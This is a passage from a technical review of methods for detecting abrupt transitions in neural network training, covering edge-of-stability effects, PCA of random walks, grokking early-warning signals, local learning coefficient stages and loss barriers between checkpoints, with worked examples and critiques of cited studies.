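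Whole-network measures can also hide a real burst, as they might have in the BERT runs. If one of 144 equally sized attention heads speeds up tenfold, their combined speed rises by only 30 per cent. Measuring each head separately avoids this.

### Learning rates and optimizers

The simplest false positive comes from a change in the learning rate, mentioned earlier as a possible cause of the BERT jumps. Dividing each update by the learning rate before comparing speeds largely removes this effect.

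The Adam optimizer can also produce a burst of weight movement after a single unusual batch, which can look like a brief burst of learning. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a steady gradient moves the weight by about the learning rate at each step. If one batch gives a gradient 100 times as large, the resulting update under common settings is about 3.3 times as long, and updates stay longer than usual for more than ten steps.

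Steps that are too long for the local curvature cause another kind of instability, called a catapult, in which the loss shoots up and then falls again. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), earlier studies have mapped how the learning rate, the network's width, its starting weights and the warmup schedule affect when catapults and related behaviour occur.

### The edge of stability

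Even with a constant learning rate, curvature can rise for a long time and then abruptly stop rising. In a valley with curvature h, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηh at each step. The weights approach the bottom only if h is below 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. A curvature of 150 then gives a factor of −0.5, so the weights switch sides at each step but get closer to the bottom. A curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so their distance from the bottom grows 2.6-fold in ten steps.

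*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, when each step uses all the training examples, the largest Hessian eigenvalue often climbs to 2 divided by the step size and hovers there. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network with a step size of 2/200 until it reached this boundary, then cut the step size to 2/300. The eigenvalue immediately began rising again. A plot of it would show a long climb, a sudden halt and a second climb, and the step size explains both the halt and the second climb.

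The weights don't diverge at the boundary, and the loss goes up and down but falls over longer periods. One proposed explanation is that the swings across the valley push the weights towards places where the valley is less steep. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect with a simple constructed function, where the sharpness ended just below 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) obtains the boundary by subtracting one gradient-descent update from the next. Neither argument involves a change in how a network does its task.

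The edge of stability also affects weight movement, because successive updates that cross back and forth over a valley in the loss have nearly opposite directions. A sudden drop in the cosine similarity between successive updates may therefore mean only that the network has reached the edge of stability.

Comparing the sharpness with 2/η isn't enough to rule this out in ordinary training. With momentum of 0.9, the boundary for full-batch training moves to 3.8/η, and according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, the batch size and the choice of optimizer move it too. A more practical check is to retrain at half the step size. If the sharpness then levels off at about twice its earlier value, the optimizer set that level.

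### Structure in plots of random paths

To look for turning points, researchers often plot a training run in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that such plots show structure even when the path is random. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the share of variance in component k is

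6 / (π²k²),

which gives 61 per cent for the first component, 15 for the second and 7 for the third. Plotted along the first two, the walk traces a smooth parabola that turns at the halfway point. Nothing happened at that point. Nearby positions on the walk resemble each other and distant ones do not, so the main component just separates early from late.

For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, the spread of variance over the training run resembled that of a random walk with a strong drift in one direction.

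Plotting the run again without its last quarter helps show whether a turn is real, because the turn of a random walk moves to the new halfway point, while a real turn stays at the same training step. The same check applies to the turn that Olsson and colleagues saw in plots of token losses. Other changes came in the same window as that turn, which would not be expected from a random walk.

A large first principal component is also weak evidence. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on six kinds of arithmetic modulo 97, four of which grokked. The first component captured 68 to 83 per cent of the variation in attention weights, and Xu concluded that training was essentially one-dimensional. These shares were 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of random walks with steps of the same length, which rules out a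 pure random walk. But a steady drift in one direction, with some noise, would also concentrate most of the variance in one component.

### Gaps between singular values

Another approach is to look for directions that stand out from the rest, but such a direction can emerge at a definite moment even when learning is smooth. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analysed a linear network that learns to copy a matrix containing a single pattern. With a step size of 0.01, each step moves the weights 1 per cent of the way towards the target. The squared singular values of the random starting weights form a continuous band. In a large square matrix with their standard amount of starting noise, their formulas imply that the pattern's value separates from the band at step 69. If the starting weights are three times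 as large, it separates at step 138. In both cases, the loss falls by about 2 per cent per step throughout.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, looks for gaps between the singular values of the weight updates instead of those of the weights. The method stacks a window of consecutive updates, typically ten, as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the weights moved along each of ten perpendicular directions. If all ten updates were identical, only one singular value would be above zero. Xu argues that transitions in learning happen when gaps between neighbouring singular values open or close.

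The main evidence comes from grokking. The gap between the second and third squared singular values shrank, on average, 33-fold on a parentheses task, 43-fold on a command-translation task and 40-fold on modular arithmetic. Xu counts gap changes before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without it. But every run with weight decay grokked, so the gap changes could come from weight decay, which acts on the weights directly, rather than from grokking. A better control would be runs with weight decay that never generalize, such as those on the two kinds of arithmetic that failed to grok in Xu's earlier study.

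Several patterns also count as support for the theory. In the attention weights themselves, a gap closes before grokking on modular arithmetic, whereas on the other two tasks a gap opens afterwards. In one parentheses run, the ratio of the two largest singular values was 1.13 at grokking and later passed 3,000. In a language model with 51 million weights, validation loss changed before the gap ratio when the window held ten updates, but after it when the window held twenty. The window size therefore needs to be fixed in advance if the gap ratio is to serve as a warning signal.

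Xu describes one test as a causal intervention, but no direction was removed from training, so the support for a link between gaps and jumps is correlational. The test used one model from one random start and compared a formula for each direction's importance with an estimate of how much that direction changed the loss. The correlation was 0.21 with a window of 10 checkpoints and 0.75 with a window of 30. A simpler formula that left out the stability of the directions reached 0.76 with a window of 10.

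### An early-warning signal for grokking

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, combines interventions with a curvature measure called the commutator defect, which is based on how the result of two training steps depends on their order. Starting from the same weights, one run trains on batch A and then batch B, and the other trains on B and then A. Both runs end at the same weights if the slope of the loss is constant, but usually at different weights if the loss curves.

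defect = (distance between the two end points) / (length of step on A × length of step on B)

The distance between the end points is roughly proportional to curvature times gradient length, and the formula divides this distance by the product of two gradient lengths. The defect therefore behaves like curvature divided by gradient length, and it doubles if gradients halve while curvature stays the same. Gradients often shrink once a network has memorized its training examples, which happens before grokking. Curvature may shrink at the same time, so plotting the gradient lengths would show how much of a rise in the defect comes from curvature.

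Xu used two tasks. In SCAN, a model with 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a model with 150,000 weights, trained on only 50 strings, reads a string of parentheses and predicts how many are open at each position. An alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and 10 times its early value.

The alarm came before grokking in 11 SCAN runs and in 14 or 15 Dyck runs (the paper gives both counts). In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000. Xu found that the lead time on SCAN grew as the grokking time to the power 1.18. Xu took an exponent above 1 as a sign that the warning improves when training is slow.

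An alarm with no information about grokking could produce the same exponent. If it had gone off at step 1,000 in all 11 SCAN runs, the lead time would be the grokking step minus 1,000, and the same fit would give an exponent of 1.21. In the Dyck runs at one learning rate, the alarm did go off at the same step, 200, from all three random starts, while grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The lead time also depends on the definition of grokking. With a threshold of 95 per cent accuracy instead of 98 per cent at three evaluations in a row, Xu dates grokking for the same three starts to steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000.

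The alarm can also go off without grokking. In Xu's modular arithmetic study, the defect rose to 30 to 50 times its early value in the two tasks that never generalized, well past the alarm level. It rose to 500 to 2,000 times in the tasks that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early on, when a warning would be useful. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives because none of the six runs without weight decay grokked. But a false positive would be an alarm in one of those runs, so the absence of grokking doesn't rule one out.

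### Five training conditions

Xu then retrained both models under five conditions to test whether the defect helps cause grokking. The table gives approximate grokking steps.

| Condition | What it changes | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| Kick | One push in the direction that separates the two routes | Did not grok in the time allowed | 1,500 |
| Noise | Repeated random pushes perpendicular to the gradient | 8,500 | About 40 per cent faster |
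| Projection | Removes the part of the gradient outside the directions learned earlier | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Penalty | Discourages that part of the gradient | Did not grok in the time allowed | Later than baseline |

These interventions show that perturbing the path of the weights can change when a network groks. The evidence that noise speeds up grokking on SCAN is weak, however. Xu reports a 32 per cent gain over the fastest baseline run, but the run with noise groks at step 8,500, only 11 per cent sooner than the baseline's 9,500. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate grok even sooner, at steps 6,500 to 7,200.

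The speed-up on Dyck is larger, but the five conditions do not include a kick of the same size in a random direction, so a kick in any direction might have the same effect. Xu made that comparison on modular arithmetic, and neither kind of kick changed the timing in 27 runs.

The projection and penalty results are the most consistent, since both interventions delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks. Xu concludes that the growth of curvature is necessary for grokking. But these interventions restrict where the weights can move, so they do not affect curvature alone. A network confined to a few of its hundreds of thousands of directions may fail for many reasons. In the modular arithmetic study, full projection onto 16 random directions also prevented grokking.

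Partial projection delayed grokking when it favoured the learned directions and had little effect when it favoured random ones. This seemed to be better evidence, but the optimizer probably explains why favouring random directions had little effect. Sixteen random directions contain less than 1 per cent of a typical gradient with 290,000 entries, so partial projection shrinks almost the whole gradient evenly. Xu's optimizer, a version of Adam, largely cancels an even rescaling, so the control with random directions was close to ordinary training.

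Xu is the only author of all three papers, and the interventions cover small networks on artificial tasks. Other researchers would need to replicate the results before anyone relied on the defect as a warning.

### Changes that gradual progress does not predict

A burst of movement in the components that do the task is evidence against the steady improvement of one mechanism, provided that the learning rate is constant and the rest of the network moves as before. If the weights behind the verb score moved at a constant speed for 6,000 steps and then 20 times as fast for 500, that would not be steady progress. The burst would still be consistent with a single mechanism whose parts speed up one another, as the two weights do.

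A change of direction is better evidence of a new mechanism. In the two-weight network the direction never changes, whereas a network that replaces a shortcut with an algorithm has to start changing different weights. But ordinary training paths also bend. *Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) extended a straight line through two checkpoints of a GPT-2 model, 50 steps apart, to predict later weights. During the middle regime of training, the predicted weights gave a loss within 5 per cent of the current one in 99 per cent of cases at 5 steps ahead, but in only 14 per cent at 50 steps. Researchers would therefore need to compare the turn at a jump with ordinary turns in the same run, and repeat that stretch of training with different batch orders to see whether the turn recurs.

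A spike in curvature alone is the weakest evidence against gradual progress, because a steadily rising attention score can produce one. The evidence is stronger if the spike recurs at the same height when the step size is halved, and if the attention scores before the softmax bend at the same time as the spike. It would be stronger still if curvature crossed a threshold fixed in advance only in runs that later generalized, with the same weight decay in all runs. The defect failed that test on modular arithmetic.

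## The local learning coefficient as a marker of stages

The local learning coefficient (LLC) reflects how many independent directions in weight space affect the loss, and how flat the loss is along them. Unlike curvature, it does not depend on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. In theory, it should stay constant while an existing mechanism strengthens, and change when a network starts or stops using a group of weights. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it to divide training into stages.

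### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let w* be a set of weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ.

Here c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. Halving the permitted loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so the low-loss region shrinks slowly when λ is small.

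With one weight and a loss of w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region shrinks as the square root of ε, so the local learning coefficient is 1/2. For losses of w⁴ and w⁶, the volume shrinks as the fourth and sixth roots of ε, so the coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6.

| Loss | Curvature at the minimum | Largest w allowed at ε = 0.0001 | Largest w allowed at ε = 0.000001 | Coefficient |
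|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 200 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 0 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 1/6 |

The functions w⁴ and w⁶ have the same Hessian at their minimum but different local learning coefficients. The local learning coefficient is the same for w² and 100w², although their curvatures differ by a factor of 100. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against thinking of the coefficient as the breadth of a valley.

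When several weights each add their own term to the loss, their coefficients add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has a coefficient of 1, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A network with d weights therefore has a coefficient of at most d/2. In the network that outputs the product of two weights, a and b, raising a while lowering b leaves the loss unchanged as long as ab stays at 1. Only one direction of change affects the loss, so the coefficient is 1/2 instead of the maximum of 1.

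The local learning coefficient could help separate the two explanations. As the imaginary copying head's contribution grows from 1 to 8, the loss becomes more sensitive to the head's weights, but the same weights matter throughout, so the coefficient should not change. If a network instead stops using a memorized table, changes to the table no longer affect the loss, and the coefficient should fall. A new mechanism that depends on as many directions as the old one would leave the coefficient unchanged, so a flat curve is weak evidence against reorganization.

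### Estimating the coefficient by perturbing the weights

Mathematicians have worked out exact coefficients for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers losses that are polynomials in two weights, which is a long way from a transformer. For real networks, researchers use an estimator that Lau and others introduced:

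estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of sampled weights − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), where each step moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch, pulls them back towards w* with strength γ, and adds random noise.

Suppose there is one weight, no pull towards w*, and nβ = 100. If the loss is w², the sampled weights have an average loss of 0.005, and multiplying by 100 gives a coefficient of 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the sampled weights spread further from the minimum, but their average loss is 0.0025, which gives a coefficient of 1/4.

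### Why a Bayesian learner would switch suddenly

The reason to expect stages comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models where many different weights produce the same outputs. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates it as examples arrive. The probability near a given solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

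F ≈ n × loss + λ × ln n.

A solution is more probable if its loss and coefficient are low. The loss term grows faster with the number of examples n, so a low loss matters more as n increases. In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The complex solution has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 20 ln n, at about 19,800 examples. Around that point, the odds shift from 100 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 100 to 1 in favor of the complex one within about 1,000 examples. This would be a sudden change from one method to another, and it would not depend on a scoring rule.

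Ordinary training differs from this picture because it follows one set of weights rather than a probability distribution over all of them. Lee and colleagues, who use the same theory, treat the Bayesian process as an idealized model of the optimizer and then test its predictions on real networks. Some theory links the two more closely. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that among equally good solutions, the noise in SGLD pulls the weights towards more degenerate ones, and that this pull grows without limit near them. The result requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover networks that use ReLU, a common activation with a kink at zero.

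Hoogland and colleagues cite experimental support from very small autoencoders. Zhongtian Chen and others found that both Bayesian learning and ordinary training of these networks switched quickly between ways of encoding the data, and that the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at those switches. Hoogland and colleagues expected larger networks to change more gradually, with brief pauses between changes, so they placed stage boundaries where the coefficient curve was nearly flat.

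### Five stages in a small language model

Their language model was a two-layer, attention-only transformer with 3.4 million weights. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, and most of the analysis used checkpoints 100 steps apart. Estimating the coefficient at all the checkpoints took around 200 hours on one graphics processor, while training the model took about 6 hours.

| Stage | Steps | Changes in the model |
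|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which, and ends within 0.3 of the lowest loss possible on that measure |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Starts to depend on information about position; gets much better at common three- and four-token sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token; the coefficient falls |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads; in-context learning improves |
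| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

The order matches the induction-head jump that Olsson and colleagues described. During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions, before there was any sign of the circuit in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Some of the circuit's development is therefore gradual and happens before the stage in which it seems to form.

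Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 52,000 weights that learned regression from examples in its input. Each input contained up to eight noisy examples of a linear rule, and the rule changed between inputs. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict values near zero, the best guess that ignores the examples. By step 40,000, it had learned to use them. Over the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, the coefficient fell and the model got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Many weights in its normalization layers shrank to zero, although training included no weight decay. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage.

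They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Every language run showed the first four stages, and in three of them the fifth stage split further. All five regression runs showed the same five stages, with little variation.

None of these stages is a jump by the abruptness ratio used earlier. If the boundaries mark the start and end of each change, LM2 lasted six times as long as the training before it, LM3 lasted 0.3 times as long, and LM4 lasted the same length of time as the training before it. The coefficient curve therefore locates periods of change more than sudden events.

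### Comparison with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the regression model to check whether ordinary curvature would have shown the same stages. Curvature and the local learning coefficient rose together at first. At about step 20,000, curvature began to fall while the coefficient kept rising, and at about step 120,000, curvature began to rise while the coefficient was falling. The Hessian statistics marked only one of the four stage boundaries.

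Because this comparison uses the coefficient to define the stage boundaries, any disagreement between the two measures can only count against the Hessian. The turn in curvature at step 20,000 may reflect a real change that the coefficient missed. Around step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in its input, though it continued to improve with the earlier ones. Hoogland and colleagues suggest, from tests on extreme inputs, that this stage may contain substages.

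In a study of grokking, the local learning coefficient added little to the Hessian trace for detecting the jump. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks to add modulo 53 from 100 random starts. The coefficient, estimated from training examples alone, rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. The Hessian trace did nearly the same. The two measures diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the coefficient kept falling and the trace rose.

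Cullen and colleagues interpret the decline as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one, but their formulas don't predict it. For their network, with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give the memorizing solution a coefficient of at most about 27,000 and the general one about 81,000, whereas their interpretation requires the general solution to have the lower coefficient. The two numbers are hard to compare because the formula for the memorizing solution assumes a frozen first layer, which leaves out two thirds of the weights. They note that the general solution would have a lower coefficient if it used fewer distinct units, but by these formulas it would have to use less than about a third of the 1,024 to fall below the memorizing solution's upper limit.

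### What the estimator responds to

The coefficient is defined at minima of the loss, and a network in mid-training is usually not at one. The sampler can then move to points of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. The pull towards w* limits this movement, and Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the pull is strong enough.

A strong pull creates a different problem. If the loss near a minimum has curvature h in some direction, that direction should contribute 1/2 to the coefficient however small h is. With the pull, it contributes

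1/2 × nβh / (nβh + γ).

Hoogland and colleagues give settings of γ = 100 and nβ of about 21.7 for the language model. With these settings, directions with curvatures of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 contribute 0.01, 0.09, 0.34 and 0.48 to the estimate. The estimate is therefore roughly a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds about 5, so it rises when a weak mechanism strengthens, even though the true coefficient should stay constant in that case.

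The verb example shows how the estimate can mislead away from a minimum. If one weight sets the steadily rising attention score, a rough calculation with the same settings gives an estimate near 0 at step 2,000, about −24 at step 6,000 and near 0 again at step 10,000. The slope is zero at the bottom of that dip, so the method would mark a stage boundary there, even though the network had only improved steadily. The effect would be smaller in a real network, whose total loss averages over many kinds of text and has a gentler slope. But a turn in the estimated coefficient still has the same shared-cause problem as a jump in attention or loss.

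One could compute the sum of 1/2 × nβh / (nβh + γ) over the Hessian's eigenvalues h and compare it with the estimate at each checkpoint. If they agreed, the estimate would contain no information beyond curvature. Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimate only with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which depend mostly on the steepest directions.

They acknowledge that it is surprising for the estimator to work far from a minimum, and they leave the explanation open. They suggest that it measures the coefficient of some other loss, for which the current weights are at a minimum. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives this idea some mathematical support by proving that if a model is insensitive to the difference between the true data and a simplified version, SGLD chains run on the two stay close together with high probability. A model that had learned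 only which token follows which might then get a sensible estimate from text with no patterns longer than two tokens.

### Sampler settings

The estimates depend heavily on the sampler's setup. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler on a single trained network, the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They concluded that estimates should be compared only under fixed settings, and that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small grokked network after calibration, but 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from another network. The estimate for a single block of the grokked network was 147, higher than the calibrated estimate for the whole network, and the estimate for a single unused unit was negative.

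Fixing the settings does not remove the problem when the network itself changes. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings suited to the end of training can make the sampler diverge at earlier checkpoints, so they also tested theirs on some earlier checkpoints. According to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable. Two studies of transformers that learn regression from examples used very different values of γ, the strength of the pull. It works out to about 67 from Hoogland and colleagues' settings but is 0.01 in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). If both papers define γ in the same way, their estimates count very different sets of directions.

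Other errors may not show up during tuning. SGLD is not guaranteed to converge, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) expects a bias that depends on the step size and lists its magnitude as an open problem.

### Boundaries that depend on the time axis

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the coefficient curve and measured its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed boundaries at peaks and troughs, where the slope is zero on any time axis. They also placed boundaries where the curve flattened without turning, provided the slope fell below a set tolerance. These boundaries depend on the choice of axis. The slope against log time equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number, so the same tolerance allows a drift per step 19 times as fast at step 900 as at step 17,000.

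Their justification is that the coefficient, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. They also say that the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance. Once these are set, the procedure needs no further human judgment to find stages, which protects against choosing boundaries to fit a preferred interpretation. This doesn't establish that other reasonable settings would give the same stages. Repeating the analysis across a range of tolerances and smoothing levels, and counting how often each boundary appears, would test that.

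### Coefficients for single heads

A coefficient for the whole network gives little information about which parts changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) computed one for each attention head in the same kind of two-layer language model, letting the sampler change only that head's weights. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape alone produced groups that matched the functions the researchers had separately assigned to the heads from their behaviour. Induction heads had lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many common token sequences.

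The researchers could also change the text on which the sampler measured the loss. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. This predicted that the head was specialized for code, and the examples where removing it hurt performance most tended to involve punctuation and syntax. Because a separate method supported the prediction, this is better evidence than a bend in the curve at the expected time.

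Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their estimates, but they believe the order of the heads is right. But the pull towards w* can also change the order. For example, if one head has 10 directions with curvature 100 and another has 30 with curvature 1, their true coefficients are 5 and 15, but the estimates with the language-model settings above would be about 4.8 and 2.7. Still, the estimates agree with the heads' functions, which suggests that they capture a real difference between heads, whether or not that difference is the coefficient itself.

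### Coincidence and cause

The evidence for the stages is that other changes occur during them. Hoogland and colleagues looked for those changes to validate the boundaries, and when stages are long and there are many possible measures, some changes will occur in each stage by chance. The induction-head measures are less open to this objection because Olsson and colleagues had already defined them. The stages recur across seeds, so they are not an accident of one run, but the coefficient and the other measures could still have a shared cause.

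Hoogland and colleagues leave a causal link between degeneracy and development to future work, although their paper's title describes degeneracy as driving development. They offer a possible mechanism for the falls in the coefficient in the regression model. When a normalization weight reaches zero, some weights in the next layer stop affecting the output, and each of them can lower the coefficient by up to 1/2. They note that this argument requires weights of exactly zero and that other changes may also have contributed.

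In this mechanism, changes in the network's structure change the coefficient. The coefficient can therefore fall because a network discards weights it no longer needs, even if its method otherwise stays the same. The free-energy trade-off does not readily explain a fall, since its typical transition lowers the loss and raises the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower coefficient at equal loss would also reduce the free energy, but idealized Bayesian learning should have favoured such a solution from the start. They say that a full theory of the stages in which the coefficient falls is an open problem.

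## Loss barriers between checkpoints

Unlike the local learning coefficient, which describes the weights around a single checkpoint, a loss barrier compares two checkpoints. It is a rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. If the network changed mechanisms between the checkpoints, weights halfway along the line may carry out neither computation well, which would make the loss there high.

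### Measuring a barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights at the two checkpoints, and L₁ and L₂ their losses. Linear interpolation moves every weight evenly from its first value to its second, so the point a fraction α of the way along is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂.

Researchers compute the loss at a few dozen such points and take

barrier = largest value of [loss at θ(α) − ((1 − α)L₁ + αL₂)].

The subtracted term is the height of a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) instead subtracts the average of the endpoint losses. This works for finished networks that perform about equally well, but checkpoints before and after a jump perform differently. If the loss falls evenly from 5 to 1 between the checkpoints, subtracting the average gives a barrier of 2 even though the loss never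 rises, while subtracting the height of the line gives 0.

Even the corrected formula can mislead across a jump. In the verb example, suppose again that a single weight sets the steadily rising attention score. Along the line between the checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 8,000, the score passes through every value in between, and the loss only falls, from 5.9 to 0.05. But the loss falls slowly at first, so it stays above the straight line between the endpoint losses, and the formula gives a barrier of about 1.5. So if one mechanism improves steadily, the loss should not rise above the higher endpoint, but the barrier can still be positive.

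Measuring the rise above the higher endpoint avoids this error but can miss a large drop in performance, because weights halfway along the line might perform very badly without exceeding a loss of 5.9. Training loss in grokking avoids this problem, because the network has fitted its training examples both before and after the jump. The loss is low at both ends, so any substantial rise between them is easy to see.

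### Two minima or one curve

A model with a single weight w and loss (w² − 1)² has minima at w = −1 and w = +1. The loss is 0 at both minima and 1 at their midpoint, w = 0, so the barrier is 1. Any continuous path between the minima must pass through w = 0, so they are separate solutions.

A loss barrier on the straight line between two points does not prove that they are separate solutions. For example, if a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is (x² + y² − 1)², the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss. At their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), x² + y² is 0.5, so the loss is 0.25, which is the height of the barrier. But an arc of the circle of radius 1 around the origin also joins the two points, and the loss is zero everywhere on it.

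The path that training took always connects two checkpoints from the same run, and researchers can record the loss along it. If the training loss stayed near zero throughout, a barrier on the straight line between the checkpoints means that the weights went around a high-loss region, not over it.

### From a barrier to a changed mechanism

A small example shows why mixing two mechanisms can fail. Suppose an image network can recognize an object by its shape or by a coloured marker that always appears with it. Each route contributes the product of its two weights, and the network's output is the sum of the two contributions. The correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. One solution sets both shape weights to 1 and both marker weights to 0, and another does the reverse. The loss is 0 at both solutions. Halfway between them all four weights are 0.5, so each route contributes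 0.25, the output is 0.5, and the barrier is 0.125.

If each route had only one weight, the halfway network would add 0.5 from each route and get the right answer, so there would be no barrier even though the endpoints use different mechanisms.

The experimental evidence began with Frankle and colleagues, who asked when the random order of the training examples stops affecting where an image classifier ends up. They were not studying mechanisms. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights.

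When the copies split at the very start of training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. With later splits the rise disappeared, allowing up to 2 percentage points for noise. This happened after 1.5 per cent of training for VGG-16, 3 per cent for ResNet-20, 16 per cent for Inception-v3 and 20 per cent for ResNet-50. Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, so a further test on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 gave every copy a full-length training run after the split, which barely changed the results. The method shows when a run becomes confined to one connected region, but not how the copies classify images.

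Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked loss barriers to the way a network solves its task. They compared 100 copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned (trained further) to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Some relied on a shortcut, answering yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. These copies would accept that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat".

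Models that relied heavily on the shortcut tended to connect with each other, as did models that relied on it less, but the loss usually rose on the line between a model of one kind and a model of the other. This rise appeared on ordinary examples, where the two groups had almost the same accuracy, 84.4 and 83.9 per cent. On examples designed to catch the shortcut, the groups averaged 30 and 10 per cent, so even the better group followed the shortcut most of the time. The barriers therefore reflected a difference in strategy that barely showed in ordinary accuracy.

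Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. If the loss along the line is 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the endpoints. The convexity gap is 0.3 because the middle point is 0.3 above the low points on either side. The convexity gap predicted accuracy on the difficult examples better than the ordinary barrier did.

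During fine-tuning on a second task, recognizing paraphrases, models near the middle of a group moved further into it, while some shortcut models near the edge drifted towards the other group. This fits the idea that early training determines which strategy a model ends up with.

RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, had barriers of similar size between its copies, but the copies did not form clear groups. They also did better on the difficult examples. A barrier between two copies of RoBERTa was therefore a poor guide to whether they used different strategies.

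### Networks that rely on a marker

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjectured in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that if two low-loss solutions cannot be connected linearly, even after allowing for symmetries of the network, they must use dissimilar mechanisms. They showed that this holds for a one-hidden-layer network on simplified data, and tested it on larger image classifiers.

In their main test, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each photograph, and the box's position indicated the object's class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while networks trained without them used the photograph. The loss rose along the straight line between the two kinds of network, though a curved path of low loss joined them. Lubana and colleagues also trained networks with the boxes and then fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. After fine-tuning with a small or medium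 learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier separated the network from that checkpoint, and the network ignored the box.

This closely parallels checkpoints on either side of a jump, since both endpoints lie on the same training trajectory. The researchers caused the change by switching the data, so they knew when it happened.

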